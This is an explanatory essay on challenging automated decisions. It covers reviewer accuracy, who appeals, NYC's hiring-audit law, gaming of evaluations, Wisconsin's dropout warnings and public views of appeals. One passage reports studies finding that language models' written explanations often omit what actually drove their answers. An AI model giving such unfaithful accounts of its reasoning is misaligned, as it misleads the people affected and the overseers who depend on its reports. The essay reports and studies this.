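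In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged fictional defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgment. An agency could easily apply this finding by hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own.

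Agudo and colleagues also cite reports about RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although in one evaluation just 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high risk reoffended. These figures don't establish that officials trusted the tool blindly, because the first covers all prisoners and the second covers only those rated high risk. If most prisoners get low ratings, officials could agree with nearly all of the tool's ratings without trusting it blindly.

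Other studies are more favourable to human judgment. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on an American child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that staff working with an algorithm produced smaller disparities in investigations than staff working without it. The disparities were also smaller than the researchers estimated the algorithm would have produced alone. This finding concerns fairness between groups and does not establish that individual decisions were more often right.

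*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports an experiment in which people who received algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but still worse than the algorithm. It also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Some reviewers can therefore improve on an algorithm even if the average reviewer does not, although a court would need a way to identify them.

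Accuracy also depends on what reviewers have to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviews of debt cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. Unassisted reviewers were right 97 percent of the time about whether the file contained a sworn declaration, but only 78 percent of the time about the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued too late. An AI system improved accuracy on the second question by about ten percentage points, although reviewers were slightly prone to accept its mistakes. The range of these results is a reason to doubt any argument that assumes one accuracy figure for all reviewers, although the reviews tested were not appeals.

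Most of this research concerns people who check a recommendation before it becomes a decision, often with much the same information the software had. An appeal can change that information. Huang and Grote point out that some errors come from outside the model's internal logic, and new evidence, like Bee's proof about the car, can reveal them. The experiments therefore give strong reason not to rely on an official glancing at every output, but weaker reason to doubt appeals in which people can submit evidence.

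Huang and Grote would require a review whenever someone shows a serious possibility of error. That is a sensible standard for opening a case, because an unnecessary review mainly wastes time. Reversing a decision needs stronger evidence, since a wrong reversal can let a fraudster keep the money.

### Who appeals

Green also objects that a right to ask for review burdens people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Medicare patients, who stood to lose a benefit rather than a social media post, also left nearly nine in ten refusals unchallenged.

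Unequal use of appeals can create unfairness that the software did not, and a bias audit of the software alone would miss it. Suppose that half of the 19,800 honest people in the fraud example live near a free legal advice centre and half do not. If 60 percent of the first half appeal and 20 percent of the second half do, the overall rate is still 40 percent. With the same reviewers, the number of innocent people still under suspicion falls from 9,900 to 4,554 in the first half and to 8,118 in the second. Appeals have helped both groups, but people without nearby advice are now almost twice as likely to remain wrongly accused.

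The gap can also spoil the data for retraining. After all the appeals, 22,077 flags remain, and 12,672 of them (57 percent) are wrong. A disproportionate number of the people wrongly flagged live far from the advice centre. If the agency treats the remaining flags as confirmed fraud, a model trained on them may learn to associate living in those areas with fraud. To avoid this, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed and use those results as well.

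### Must a contestable model be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often perform as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. Institutions sometimes say that people must choose between a model they understand and a model that works well, which Rudin calls a myth for many important decisions. Predictive multiplicity supports her case, because if many models are equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

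Her best-known example is a short set of rules that predicts who will be arrested again within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A 30-year-old whose file wrongly lists a fourth offence could see at once that the mistake had changed his result. A 19-year-old man could also see why he had been classed as a risk but, with no mistake to correct, he could only argue that courts should not judge people by their age and sex.

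Rudin is also sceptical of tools that explain a complicated model after the fact. An explanation that always matched the model's behaviour could replace the model, and any other explanation will sometimes mislead the person who relies on it. Freiesleben and colleagues also found that even a correct explanation of the usual kind may reveal a mistake about somebody else.

However, COMPAS was easy to match, and Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit into a table. Complicated models have had a much clearer advantage with images, speech and ordinary text. The researchers behind the pneumonia model that misjudged patients with asthma also faced a real trade-off between accuracy and readability. In the 1990s, they found that a neural network predicted deaths better than simpler methods, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. In 2015,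 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a newer, readable kind of model did about as well as the best methods on the same problem, which largely removed the trade-off.

People can contest a model's decisions even if the model is complex. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that institutions write down precise rules that every decision must obey, and keep the records needed to check disputed decisions against those rules. Its example is Lufthansa, whose automated system raised some fares by up to 30 percent after a competitor went bankrupt. A rule might require the airline to sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones. An investigator could use sales records to check whether the airline had followed the rule, without understanding the pricing model. Telangana could have had a rule that no family loses its food card over a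 car unless the name and address on the registration match the family's.

Aler Tubella and colleagues expect appeals to work best where the regulations are clear. An appeal can show that a decision broke a rule, but not that a borrower would have repaid. Even simple decisions can be hard to contest. Robodebt's victims struggled to stop it although its arithmetic was easy to follow.

Language models can decide a complicated case and write out their reasons in plain English, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They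 Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But an inaccurate explanation can misdirect an appeal. If a model's explanation gives an applicant's short employment history as the reason for a refusal when her postcode made the difference, she may spend weeks collecting letters from past employers and be refused again. A rerun of the kind Stewart proposes, with only the postcode changed, would help her more. The lender would need to run each version many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

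## Why do institutions vouch for the model and not for its decisions?

A lender could test whether an applicant's postcode affected a refusal by rerunning the application with many different postcodes and changing nothing else. Lenders are more likely to publish an accuracy score or a bias audit, which is evidence about the model rather than about any one decision. Institutions have several reasons for preferring this kind of evidence, and some of them are legitimate.

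### One test or thousands of inquiries

The simplest reason is that testing a model costs less than checking its decisions. An agency with 10,000 old cases can run a new model on all of them in an afternoon, before anyone's income depends on it, and reuse the cases to test the next version. But the agency may have to send somebody to a family's house to find out whether it was right to refuse them. If each inquiry costs $300, checking 10,000 refusals costs $3 million.

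Institutions cannot find out whether some decisions were right, however much they spend, because of the problem of selective labels. An employer, for example, never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The model's test score leaves out the same outcomes, but the percentage doesn't show that they are missing.

Institutions also fail to collect evidence while they can. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, and each finds it 94 percent accurate on its own patients. The first hospital introduced the model through a randomised trial, so it can compare results with and without the model, and it records every time a clinician overrides it. The second let clinicians use the model whenever they liked and kept no such records. Srivastava and Sah think only the first hospital can defend its decision to keep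 using the model, because the second cannot go back and create the comparison.

They focus on what managers need to know. A patient at the first hospital still could not tell from this evidence whether her own diagnosis was right, although the record of overrides would help anyone investigating it.

### Numbers and blame

An Australian minister defended Robodebt by quoting its accuracy, which cost does not explain. The historian Theodore Porter suggests another motive in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), where he argues that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust them. He writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Corps increasingly standardised its cost-benefit calculations as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects.

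A caseworker who wrongly overrules her software has to defend her own judgment, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can point to its accuracy figure, and her managers can point to the supplier who measured it. But people who distrust officials may also want a rule that limits officials' discretion, so a calculation that protects a caseworker from blame can also protect a claimant from the caseworker's prejudices. Porter's cases make the explanation plausible, but they are much older than these systems and cannot establish how much of today's behaviour it accounts for.

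### Checking the checks

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power observes that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls because examining the work itself would take too long. An auditor of a benefits office might confirm that it has a complaints procedure and that managers sign the monthly reports, without reading a single claim. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification". They reassure outsiders whether or not claimants get correct decisions, and staff learn to produce the records that auditors look for.

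Courts can then give those records legal weight. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up grievance procedures. Judges came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and several colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the judges had to rule on things they could not observe directly.

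Bias inside a model is hard to observe, so judges may well defer to a bias audit in the same way. This is an extrapolation from cases about human managers, though, and judges do sometimes examine more than the paperwork. The English judge who examined Horizon rejected the Post Office's statistical argument, and the Arkansas lawsuits exposed errors that the department had missed.

### New York's hiring law

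Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a low ratio must publish it but can keep using the tool unless another law forbids that.

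Local Law 144 offers a rejected applicant very little. She can ask the employer to assess her in another way, but the employer need not agree unless another law requires it, for instance because she has a disability. She cannot sue under Local Law 144, although she can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and applicant notices from 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human discretion and lets each employer judge whether its own tool does. If two employers used identical software, one could be exempt because it gave the score less weight. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Employers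 also have a reason not to publish. The fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad ratio might lead to a discrimination case that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About 16 percent of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores randomly, so the results may have been unrelated to how the tool treats people.

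Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.9, but it also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50 instead, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers, and found that 70 percent of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, however, and when the researchers assumed that they resembled the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

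The ratio may also measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

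Vendors hold much of the evidence that would settle such questions. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's software and training data. The city can regulate local employers but not a software company based elsewhere. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also pool data from many employers, so a company can post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring.

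The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by New York's State Comptroller of the department's first two years of enforcement. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the department.

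The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. Better enforcement could produce more audits and more honest ones, but the law would still give a rejected applicant no way to show that the tool was wrong about her.

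### Rules written for products

Local Law 144 at least prescribes a statistic. Many other rules treat software as a product that someone should test and document before use, and let the organisation responsible for it choose the test. This approach works for kettles, because nearly every kettle made to a safe design will be safe. But well-designed software that matches records can still leave a family without food because one of the records is false.

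*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that the freedom to choose a test can matter a great deal, using a task that public bodies might give to a language model. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, such as Law and Crime. Human coders had already sorted the same questions, and she counted the model as accurate when it agreed with them. She compared eight reasonable set-ups. The standard one included a full description of each topic and six examples. Others, for example, left out the examples or told the model to reason step by step before it answered.

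The eight set-ups were between 68.2 and 70.3 percent accurate, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An organisation that looked only at these scores could reasonably have picked any of them. But the choice would have changed the results for about a quarter of the questions. For the 1,199 questions that have an answer from every set-up, Yorke's figures break down like this:

| | Questions | Share |
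|---|---|---|
| All eight gave the same topic as the human coders | 717 | 59.8% |
| All eight gave the same topic, but the coders gave another | 191 | 15.9% |
| The eight disagreed with one another | 291 | 24.3% |

Yorke then dropped the 291 disputed questions, as an organisation might if it decided to test only clear cases. The standard set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no labels changed. It had answered only about 40 percent of the disputed questions correctly, compared with 717 of the remaining 908. The exclusions also affected some topics more than others, removing half of the questions about public lands.

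Human review depended just as heavily on the set-up. Yorke tried a rule that would send an answer to a person whenever the model's score for it was below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule flagged anything from 0.9 to 41.0 percent of the answers. An organisation could truthfully say that people check all its uncertain cases and be checking almost none. (The lowest figure comes from the set-up that reasoned step by step. The software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so Yorke does not conclude that reasoning makes models more confident.)

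Even with the same set-up, 65 of the 1,200 questions changed topic at least once over five identical runs. Yorke made those runs about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in between, so the disagreement among the eight set-ups may not all come from the set-ups.

These results come from one older model on one task, and sorting parliamentary questions is very different from deciding claims. The human coders can also be wrong. When an MP asked about a women's refuge that was short of money, the coders and five of the set-ups classed the question as Law and Crime, but the other three chose Social Welfare, which is just as defensible. The overall results were also stable, with the same five topics the most common every time. A newer model might well score higher, but an organisation could still raise the model's score by leaving out the hard cases.

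Yorke then read 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they would catch such problems. Both sets say organisations should test their systems, monitor them and have people review important outputs. But they mostly let the companies that provide the systems and the public bodies that use them choose the measures and pass marks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set suitable measures and thresholds in advance, and in many cases lets them assess their own compliance. It also gives individuals some rights, including a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The British government's AI Playbook calls for objective measures but names no threshold. A separate British testing framework suggests, as an example, that reviewers should find more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable.

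In Yorke's experiment, leaving out disputed cases added nine points to the score, which would be enough for a system that scored 72 percent to pass a mark of 80. None of the passages she cites deals specifically with this practice, although broader duties might still forbid it. Some of the guidance is better, such as a guide by six national audit offices that recommends running the same prompt several times. Yorke sees good reasons to leave organisations some freedom, because an error rate that is harmless in sorting letters would be unacceptable in stopping benefits, but she wants them to justify their choices and report which cases they left out. She studied the documents' requirements and recommendations, not whether anyone follows them.

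### Parity is easier than authority

In a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argue that work on bias can distract people from asking whether a system should exist. Facial recognition is their clearest example. If it makes more mistakes about people with dark skin, engineers can narrow the gap by collecting more photographs, but the police can then track those people more reliably. Better accuracy doesn't settle whether the police should have the authority to scan crowds at all.

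Powles and Nissenbaum accept that bias is a real problem, and a man arrested because of a bad match has every reason to want it fixed. Their point is about which problems get attention. Local Law 144 is a good example, since it requires auditors to compare groups but does not require them to check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

Even parity between groups may not mean fewer errors. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied software that predicts which college students will drop out, so that advisers can offer them help. Colleges usually buy such software from vendors whose contracts forbid them to change the model, so they can only adjust its output. The researchers used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test six such adjustments on a model of their own, which they treated as if a vendor controlled it. The adjustments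 moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size to determine whether it was disadvantaged.

Suppose a college's software flags 40 of 100 domestic students and 10 of 100 international students for extra help, and the college evens out the rates by flagging 25 of each. If the 15 domestic students it drops were struggling and the 15 international students it adds were doing fine, the college's dashboard shows perfect parity, but 15 more students have lost help they needed. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" and blame it on the limits that contracts impose, not on any wish to deceive. They studied a single college under simulated constraints, so their results are a warning about such adjustments more than a measure of how often they fail.

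### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An institution can also vouch for a prediction when nobody knows whether acting on it helps. For more than a decade, Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System to predict which younger pupils will not finish high school on time. Schools receive the predictions and decide what to do. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, 2023) evaluates the system using nearly ten years of data.

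The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. To find out whether its warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a "high risk" label. These pupils were almost alike, so if the label led schools to give useful help, the labelled pupils should have graduated more often. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

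A model can rank pupils well and still raise many false alarms. The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that when Wisconsin's system predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and that false alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. The high share of wrong predictions is another case of the base-rate problem, because most pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time.

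Better predictions would not necessarily have helped. If a school knows exactly which 60 pupils will drop out but has no tutors to offer them, all 60 will still drop out. Only 45 would drop out if the school knew just that its whole district was in trouble, but hired tutors who kept a quarter of those pupils in school. Perdomo and colleagues make a similar argument. They found that Wisconsin could target help about as well by choosing schools and districts as by scoring individual pupils, because so much of a pupil's risk can be predicted from their surroundings.

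The evidence from elsewhere is not much more encouraging. McConvey and colleagues cite research that found little evidence that help triggered by such systems keeps students enrolled. Wisconsin's accuracy figure was true and useful to anyone who wanted to know which students were at risk, but the state could not use it to judge whether the system was worth having.

### Why test the model at all?

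Evidence about decisions has a serious drawback because it is available only after someone has made them. A claimant can win an appeal only after the agency has refused her, and a sample of last year's mistakes consists of people the agency has already harmed. Testing a model before using it can prevent such harm. Anyone who had read MiDAS's rules before October 2013 could have seen that it would treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, and Michigan could have fixed that before accusing anyone.

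*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside assessors who examine a system repeatedly while its developers are still building it, since problems are usually cheaper to fix early. The assessors would interview everyone involved, including people the system affects, and look at results as well as procedures. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They consider the results promising but early, and do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to better outcomes.

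Tests of a model can also reveal patterns that no individual could see. Suppose a hiring tool passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,000 of 10,000 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, another 1,000 women would have passed. Each rejected woman knows only her own result, but an auditor with the full data can quickly find the gap.

Many of New York's problems are reasons to improve audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format and tests that cover more groups, which would improve the evidence about hiring tools. Even an excellent audit would not show that an employer was right to reject a particular woman.

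### Checking the decisions themselves

An institution that wanted to vouch for its decisions could do four things, which together resemble the quality control that Mashaw wanted alongside hearings:

1. Pick closed cases at random and decide them again.
2. Publish the share that were wrong, next to the number of appeals and reversals.
3. Measure how long a wronged person waits until the institution has put things right.
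4. Trace the cause of each mistake and reopen the cases of everyone else it affected.

The sample has to include people who never complained, and it should draw separately on refusals and approvals. In the earlier fraud example, the software flagged 29,300 of a million claimants, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 29 flagged people. The reviewers should not know the original decision, since it could sway them. They also need to look beyond the file, because a reviewer who had only Telangana's database would have refused Bismillah Bee again.

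The sample need not be large. If 20 of 400 refusals are wrong, the error rate is probably between about 3 and 8 percent. At $300 a case, reviewing 400 refusals costs $120,000, which an agency that saves millions by automating can easily afford. But the reviewers' own mistakes can badly distort the result. If 2 percent of the decisions are wrong and reviewers are right 95 percent of the time, they will report an error rate of 6.8 percent, and most of the decisions they call wrong will be correct. A second, more thorough review of every disagreement would remove many of these mistakes.

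Re-deciding cases also makes reversal rates much more informative. The two imaginary insurers in the earlier example both reversed 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed, although one had wrongly refused 100 people and the other 800. If reviewers re-decided 50 refusals that nobody appealed from each insurer, they would expect to find at most one mistake at the first and about 40 at the second.

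The waiting time should run from the wrong decision until the person has the money or care she should have had. An average that covers only finished corrections would be misleading. If an agency corrects 90 mistakes in ten days each and leaves another ten people waiting for two years, that average is ten days. It would leave out Bee, whose family still had no card more than two years after the refusal. The agency should therefore also publish how many people are still waiting and for how long.

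Institutions should separately count the corrections they make for people who did not complain, because they find it easy to correct only the person who did. Robodebt's victims won hundreds of tribunal cases while the department kept sending out the same kind of debt. If an agency discovers that its software confuses people who share a surname, and finds 3,000 refusals that this may have caused, it should report how many it has re-examined and how many people have received what it owed them. It should not wait for them to apply. When India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to check about 1.9 million cancelled food cards, only about 492,000 people applied.

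These methods work best when a right answer exists. For a prediction, reviewers can check whether the data were accurate, whether staff followed the rule and whether the file left out something important. They cannot find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A sample also helps only the people in it and those who share their problem. Someone refused because of a single typing error will probably not be in the sample, and she still needs a way to complain.

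The United States already does some of this for food stamps. Every month, states re-investigate a random sample of households that receive them and review a separate sample of refusals and terminations. Federal staff then check part of the states' work. States can owe the federal government money if they persistently pay the wrong amounts, but wrongful refusals count towards a different error rate that carries no such penalty. States therefore have a stronger financial reason to avoid overpaying a family than to avoid wrongly refusing one.

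Power's criticism of audits applies here too. Federal prosecutors alleged that several states had hired a consultant who taught their reviewers to give cases with errors extra scrutiny, so they could explain the errors away or drop the cases from the sample. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle the claims. The federal government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not rely on the states' figures. The states had been re-deciding real cases, as they should, but they also had a financial interest in what the reviewers found. An institution that checks its own decisions should at least report every case it drops from the sample and let someone with no stake in the result judge the reason.

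## Do people accept accurate decisions they cannot challenge?

An agency could publish a credible error rate if it re-decided a fair sample of its cases. Some claimants might then accept a refusal without wanting to appeal, but others might reject even a correct refusal because nobody had listened to them. Psychologists have studied such reactions for decades, mostly in cases decided by human officials.

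### Losing after a fair hearing

The best-known work is *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) by the psychologist Tom Tyler. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police or courts had treated them fairly tended to see those authorities as more legitimate, even if the result had gone against them. To them, fair treatment meant things like a chance to tell their side and an official who seemed honest, neutral and polite.

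To separate the effect of how people are treated from the effect of the result they get, researchers compare people who got the same result. Suppose two drivers both get a speeding ticket, and the one who got to explain herself thinks better of the police. The ticket can't account for the difference, but her earlier opinions might, since someone who already trusts the police may remember the same officer as fairer. Tyler's second round of interviews let him take earlier opinions into account. Experimenters can go further by choosing at random who gets a hearing.

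In most of these studies, a good result means the one the person wanted, whether or not it was correct. A speeding driver who talks her way out of a ticket, for example, gets a good result from an incorrect decision. The studies are therefore better evidence about how people respond to results they don't want than about how much they value accuracy.

### What a right to appeal adds

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine online surveys, each of 384 to 538 Americans, about decisions that companies make with software. Participants read 20 to 30 short descriptions of programs that chose advertisements or songs, took down videos, hired people or paid insurance claims. In one, a program might turn down an applicant for a grocery store job, and the company might tell her that she could appeal to a review board. Participants used a slider to rate how far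 they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100.

One of the surveys, with 500 people, varied the type of decision, the result and the safeguard. These were the average effects on the rating:

| Change in the description | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Bad result instead of a good one | −27.4 |
| Appeal to a review board, instead of mere notice that a program decided | +8.3 |
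| Yearly outside audit, instead of mere notice | +3.0 |
| Professional hired to oversee the program, instead of mere notice | −0.4 (no clear effect) |
| Impact assessment, instead of mere notice | −4.6 |

The right to appeal was the most effective safeguard, but its 8-point effect made up for less than a third of the effect of a bad result. Martin and Waldman also compare ratings across surveys. Bad results had an average rating of −4 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18 when the description included an appeal, while ratings of good results hardly changed. This 22-point gain is less reliable than the 8-point effect because it compares different people in different surveys.

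An appeal did not make people accept a reason they thought was wrong. When people read that the program had relied partly on race, their ratings of even good results averaged −34 without an appeal and −25 with one.

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports an experiment on loan decisions that she and her colleagues first published in 2023. They varied whether 267 people got an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and appeals made them think the procedure was fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. In a later study, she did find that human involvement improved people's views, but it also mattered who the humans were, what kind of model they used and where the data came from, so telling people only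 that there is "a human in the loop" may leave out information they want.

### When appeals made no difference

Other experiments have found little or no benefit from offering appeals. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several ways of appealing against a social media platform's decision to remove content. Compared with having no appeal, none of them improved people's sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness.

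Participants' written appeals suggest a reason. Some disputed the decision, but others objected to the goal of moderating content, to leaving it to software, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only check whether a post broke the rules cannot address an objection to the rules themselves. Similarly, a benefits claimant who thinks the agency has the wrong income on file may welcome a review, but a review will probably not change the decision for someone who thinks the income limit is too low.

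*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a preregistered study of 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, varied who made a moderation decision, whether users could contest it, and whether it matched what the participant wanted. Agreement with the decision mattered most. The chance to contest had little effect by itself, with only a marginal benefit in Indonesia. Participants rated algorithmic decisions highest when they agreed with them and the decisions were contestable, but ratings dropped significantly when a contestable algorithmic decision went against a participant's preference.

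That seems to conflict with Martin and Waldman's finding that an appeal helped most after a bad result, but the two studies covered different kinds of decisions. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, a bad result was bad for the person in the description, such as an insurer's refusal to pay. The TikTok users were judging whether a platform should show something to other people, and someone who wants a video removed may not be pleased to learn that its maker can appeal the removal.

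### How much accuracy is oversight worth?

None of these experiments told people how accurate the software was. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) comes closest to testing accuracy and process together. It described government decisions about road repairs, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole, and said that between 10 and 50 percent of the decisions had been wrong. In some descriptions the agency had told citizens about the program, in some it had hired a professional to oversee the decisions, and in others it had done neither. A group of 294 people rated these descriptions on the same scale, and another 305 rated similar decisions made by humans.

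Accuracy mattered a great deal. Programs that were wrong 10 percent of the time averaged 18, compared with 0 for those wrong 20 percent of the time and −26 for those wrong half the time. Overall, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered a program's average by about 11 points. The same increase lowered the average for human decision-makers by about 15, so people were, if anything, more forgiving of errors by software.

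An overseer raised ratings by about 11 points compared with notice alone, about as much as cutting the error rate by 10 percentage points. Compared with having neither notice nor oversight, an overseer raised ratings by about 34 points. These figures imply that people would rate an overseen program that was wrong 40 percent of the time about as highly as an undisclosed one that was wrong 10 percent of the time.

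That should worry anyone who treats acceptance as a sign of quality, because the overseer had no stated effect on the error rate. A program that wrongly denies care to 40 percent of patients is disastrous whether or not someone oversees it. Participants may have assumed that she would catch future mistakes, which would make their ratings more sensible. Having an overseer also raised ratings more when more was at stake, by about 19 points for parole and 13 for health services, with no clear increase for potholes.

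Having an overseer is different from having a right to appeal, however, and the lowest error rate tested was 10 percent. Ratings fell fastest between 10 and 20 percent, so people may care a lot about differences between low error rates, which institutions usually claim to have. Researchers could test whether people accept accuracy in place of appeals by randomly assigning participants to one of four systems, with error rates of 2 or 10 percent and with or without a right to appeal. They would also need to tell some participants that the system had wrongly refused them, because someone who is happy to give up appeals for 98 percent accuracy may feel differently after a wrongful refusal.

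### Do people put accuracy first?

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans to choose between accuracy and other goals. Each participant considered software that assessed people for one of four purposes: setting health insurance premiums, hiring, sentencing or setting mortgage rates.

Before making any trade-offs, participants rated human and automated decisions separately. For hiring, 76 percent found human decisions acceptable, compared with 44 percent for automated ones. People also preferred humans for mortgages and, by a smaller margin, for prison sentences, but the difference for insurance was not significant. Those who favoured humans often said a person could consider circumstances missing from the data. Those who favoured software thought it would be faster, more consistent and less prejudiced.

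When fairness conflicted with accuracy, most people chose accuracy, from 68 percent for hiring to 80 percent for prison sentences. Most also chose accuracy over security, meaning protection against someone tampering with the software. Their other choices depended more on the setting. When reducing bias conflicted with reducing the risk that an employee could discover whose sensitive data had trained the software, 76 percent chose less bias for hiring, but 60 percent chose privacy for mortgages. More people chose security than fairness for mortgages, insurance and prison sentences, but opinion was almost evenly split for hiring.

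The way the researchers described bias probably affected the fairness results. The most accurate software option strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, while the option with no favouritism gave highly incorrect results. Participants were choosing between an advantage for one group and mistakes about almost everyone. Some explained that favouring a group seemed less harmful than penalising one, although when people compete for a job, favouring one group disadvantages the others. People were far less tolerant in Martin and Waldman's surveys, where the factor was race instead of hair colour.

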